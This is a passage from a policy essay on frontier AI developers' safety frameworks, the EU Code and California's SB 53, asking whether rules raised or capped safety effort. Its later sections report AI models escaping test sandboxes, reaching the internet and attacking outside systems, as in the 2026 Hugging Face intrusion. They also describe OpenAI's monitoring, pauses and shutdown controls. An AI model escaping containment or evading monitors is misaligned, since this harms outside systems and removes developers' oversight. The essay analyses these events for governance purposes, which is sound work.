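| Meta | Framework since February 2025, covering hacking and chemical and biological weapons | Declined to sign the Code |
| xAI | Draft framework only | Signed the Code's safety chapter and published a finished framework in August 2025 |

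xAI made the largest change to its written safety policy. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and released the final version on 20 August, less than three weeks after the European duties began. Those duties may have prompted a lagging company to catch up, but xAI had other reasons to act that summer. Its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages in July, and critics had attacked the company for releasing a new model without a safety report.

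Manipulation offers clearer evidence that the rules influenced developers, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. The Code then required signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the Code and SB 53. Google DeepMind added manipulation in the same period. SB 53 doesn't list manipulation, so the European rules are the likely cause.

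The new entry on manipulation, though, commits OpenAI to very little extra work before a release. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it, which may well be correct.

Much of the rest restates for regulators what OpenAI had already decided. The top hacking tier has the same wording as the "Critical" threshold in the company's April 2025 framework. Some parts are new, such as a yearly assessment of the framework and a public log in which OpenAI justifies any material change within 30 days. The log should help outsiders notice when a commitment gets weaker, which used to require comparing two versions line by line.

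OpenAI's public text on outside testing is weaker than the Code's call for independent evaluators, saying only that the company "may solicit" outside input. The public document is a summary, and the full version for European regulators may be firmer.

### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI describes the governance framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements". It still uses the older Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it wrote its compliance document.

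The split is a sensible response to SB 53, which fines developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company can put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. This removes one reason a standard might cap safety effort, because doing more than the minimum no longer automatically creates a new legal duty. But it also lets the company drop the extra commitments more easily. The voluntary document still carries some legal risk, since Kodama and Chen count misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the possible violations of SB 53.

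At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the governance framework. Safety staff can propose changes, but lawyers decide which ones the company needs to stay compliant. This process is reasonable for maintaining a compliance document, but it probably won't work well for discovering new dangers.

### Commitments that became weaker

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left the threshold and safeguards to be set later. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category before either had been set. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but under this policy no test result commits it to add safeguards. The new version also dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

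These changes came within two months of SB 53 taking effect. Competition explains them better than a capping effect, in which a legal duty to assess cyberattacks would have made a voluntary promise seem unnecessary. In 2026 Anthropic described safety as "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers, and a company that believes this gains little by stopping alone.

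Its rivals reason in similar ways. Google DeepMind states that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI also judges a model partly by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what rivals' models already make possible.

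Marginal risk is a reasonable idea that can go badly wrong when every developer uses it. Suppose the first model that can help with a certain crime adds $100 million of expected harm, and each later one adds $5 million because criminals already have the first. Every later developer can honestly report a small marginal risk. If each developer expects another to release first, none takes responsibility for the $100 million.

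Developers other than Anthropic have also weakened their safety commitments. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, which rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, had warned that many of them were quietly walking back such commitments. Neither the Code nor SB 53 stops a developer from weakening a voluntary commitment. A company can even replace the framework that binds it under SB 53.

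### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and includes the supporting quotations and reasons so that others can dispute the scores.

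Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Most scored close to zero on risks nobody has identified yet. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often rest on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

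Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would give a score of 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. It was narrowest in risk analysis, where the figures were 39 and 17 percent, probably because some of the methods don't exist yet.

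A standard based on the median framework would require little from the better half of the industry. If the standard instead combined the best existing practice on each point, even Anthropic would have to promise a good deal more, but only things a competitor had already found practical to promise. So an industry-written standard built this way need not cap the leaders' safety effort.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practices, so a company can score badly despite excellent undocumented work, or score well with a framework it ignores. The criteria also follow a model of risk management whose lead author, Siméon Campos, took part in the evaluation, so a company with a different but workable approach would lose points. Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates its February revision. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also treats the real-world effectiveness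 of these frameworks as uncertain.

### What a common threshold would need

Comparing promises is hard partly because developers define danger differently. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would enable, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could cross one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues therefore try to translate both into expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

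attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose without AI there are 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million. Expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 percent, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The method then adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. If restricting access to vetted customers leaves a fifth of the exposure, the model adds $40 million. Releasing the weights openly could raise the figure above $200 million, because users can remove the safeguards. These numbers are invented, and the paper's own inputs are mostly illustrative guesses too.

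The attempt shows how far the field is from a performance standard for the worst risks. For hacking, the calculation works, but the inputs are uncertain. One estimate puts global cybercrime losses at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any number. They had more success with AI that automates AI research, where they propose watching for a jump in the measured rate of progress.

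They want a common minimum that leaves each company free to be stricter. That is the right way to avoid a capping effect, but someone would need the power to audit developers and penalise any that fell short.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 was meant to produce information first and stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and gives government bodies some means of checking their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still needs better capacity to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. As an implementation guide, it is more helpful on how SB 53 should work than on how far it has changed developers' behaviour. One member of the writing group has since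 joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

Developers were trusted to comply well before there was a system for checking that they did. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance.

SB 53's first big test, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, went poorly. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. That conclusion is understandable, because most of the law's categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, but it excludes behaviour in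 tests designed to provoke deception. LawAI thought it was far from clear whether the breach triggered a duty to report in California, New York or Illinois.

The public learned the details anyway, from OpenAI and outside investigators. In this case OpenAI disclosed more than the state believed it had to, though an attack on another company would have been hard to keep quiet. Within weeks, OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's (2026) Engadget report, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

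California Governor Newsom has signed a version of SB 813, which had stalled in 2025, to create a framework for independent verification organisations. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November a state report went further and recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. It also recommended compulsory outside testing throughout a model's life and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to act on most of these recommendations. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

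### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said no extra security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

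*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, from the company's own technical account, that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI missed or failed to act on several more signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Hugging Face then detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

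Hindsight makes such warnings look more decisive than they were. A large company receives many internal complaints about security, and journalists don't write about the ones that executives acted on or that proved wrong. Reuters found that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). But the two employees identified the specific weakness, and the executives gave the release date as their reason for leaving it alone.

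An audit of procedures might have missed all of this. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious catastrophic risks, and signatories of the Code promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk. These employees did get their warnings to executives, and the failure was in what the executives decided next. An assessor who checked only that warnings could reach executives would have found no problem.

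OpenAI's governance framework has the same problem. In it, OpenAI writes that it runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default. A model can still escape from a sandbox that fits this description, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the intrusion broke the promise. OpenAI also cites ISO 27001 certification, the best-known certificate for information security. After the intrusion, it had to remove potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and cut back permanent access rights. The framework is undated, so the certificate may be newer than the breach, and it may never have covered the research systems. Either way, a customer couldn't have relied on it to judge how well OpenAI contained a model under test.

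*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every security report seriously and acts promptly on outside findings, but acknowledged that it had to improve faster. It adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed models that left their test environments and attacked outside systems. OpenAI had the most incidents that it classed internally as concerning. That could mean that it contained its models less well or that it looked harder for incidents.

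These incidents happened at four companies, which suggests a weakness in the whole approach. Developers built their safety frameworks around the decision to release a model, but these accidents happened before release. OpenAI's governance framework covers models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally.

### The pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face intrusion, and preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

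This is safety effort in the full sense because it took time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. In a rare disclosure, it also said that monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

Before the intrusion, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and left out some work in which models used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

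No statute required the pause, but OpenAI had promised something like it. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to putting safeguards in place during the development of any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not it planned a release. Executives could reject their safety advisers' recommendations, so nothing forced them to keep the promise, but they broadly did. This is evidence that a written framework can guide a company under pressure. The promise was in the voluntary document, and the legal one is less explicit about stopping development.

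A sceptic could attribute the pause in training to commercial motives. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees capacity for waiting customers, so the company gives up less than it seems to. But the monitoring uses the same scarce capacity, and a company that only wanted to serve more customers would be unlikely to add it.

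The August measures didn't fully work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, which nuclear operators also write, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI, so the early versions will presumably fall well short of nuclear practice.

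By 18 November OpenAI was training frontier models without a live internet connection. Its systems automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and they can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI. An outside auditor could check most of them in an afternoon, for example by ordering a halt and timing it.

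### Law, accidents, staff, customers and rivals

The rules seem to best explain changes in documents, such as the return of manipulation, the public change log and perhaps the timing of xAI's framework. They explain little of the money and delay that OpenAI accepted in August. The maximum fine under SB 53 is trivial beside the cost of a two-week halt in training, and the state didn't think OpenAI even had an incident to report.

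The intrusion explains the August measures much better. They came soon after it, the company gave it as a reason, and the new controls address the failures that caused it. The Astra results were also a reason to act, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done after either one alone.

Staff had less influence than their knowledge warranted, and their warnings changed nothing until an accident confirmed them. Staff pressure may have mattered more in September, when Siddiqui linked Sam Altman's interest in a wider slowdown to resignations and public warnings by former researchers. By then, though, the intrusion had made those warnings far more persuasive.

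There is hardly any sign that customers drove these changes, which mostly protect people other than customers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Competition mostly worked against safety effort. It created the rush in which the two employees were overruled, and it probably explains why Anthropic backed away from stopping alone. It has also led developers to advocate common rules. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk called for rival companies to test one another's models. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds that developers could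 pass only after showing adequate safeguards. It argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned Rubio-Licht in an interview that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent that, she wanted measurement standards, a duty to fix whatever evaluators find, and a clear allocation of responsibility. OpenAI's handling of its own employees' warnings supports the duty to fix problems in particular, because the company had the warnings but no obligation to act on them.

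### Lifting the laggards or recording the leaders

Supporters of standards can make a fair case from this record. The slowest of the five companies finished its framework as the European duties began. Companies now assess a risk that at least one of them had dropped, and they must explain their revisions in public. As far as outsiders can see, no company cut back to the legal minimum, and OpenAI went well past it.

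A sceptic would answer that the rules mostly recorded what the leading developers already did. On this view, the rules led xAI to produce a document and the leaders to produce a second one, but the expensive changes followed an accident that the rules neither prevented nor required anyone to report.

The sceptical account fits the evidence on effort better, but the supporters are right about disclosure. One should expect this from rules that mainly require disclosure. No frontier developer has yet faced a standard with outside auditors and a required level of safety, so this pattern is weak evidence about the effects of such a standard.

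Five companies provide little evidence for either conclusion. Meta is a poor control because it still has duties under the EU law and SB 53. Rules, accidents, resignations and new capabilities all came within months of one another. OpenAI appears most in the record partly because it had the most public accident and published a lot about its response. Google DeepMind may have made equally large changes without announcing them, or it may have made none.

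OpenAI's monitoring figure, 20 percent of the relevant computing power, could eventually allow a better test of whether standards raise or cap safety effort. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI required developers to use 10 percent for monitoring, an auditor could check the records to see whether OpenAI stayed at 20 percent and whether its rivals rose to 10.
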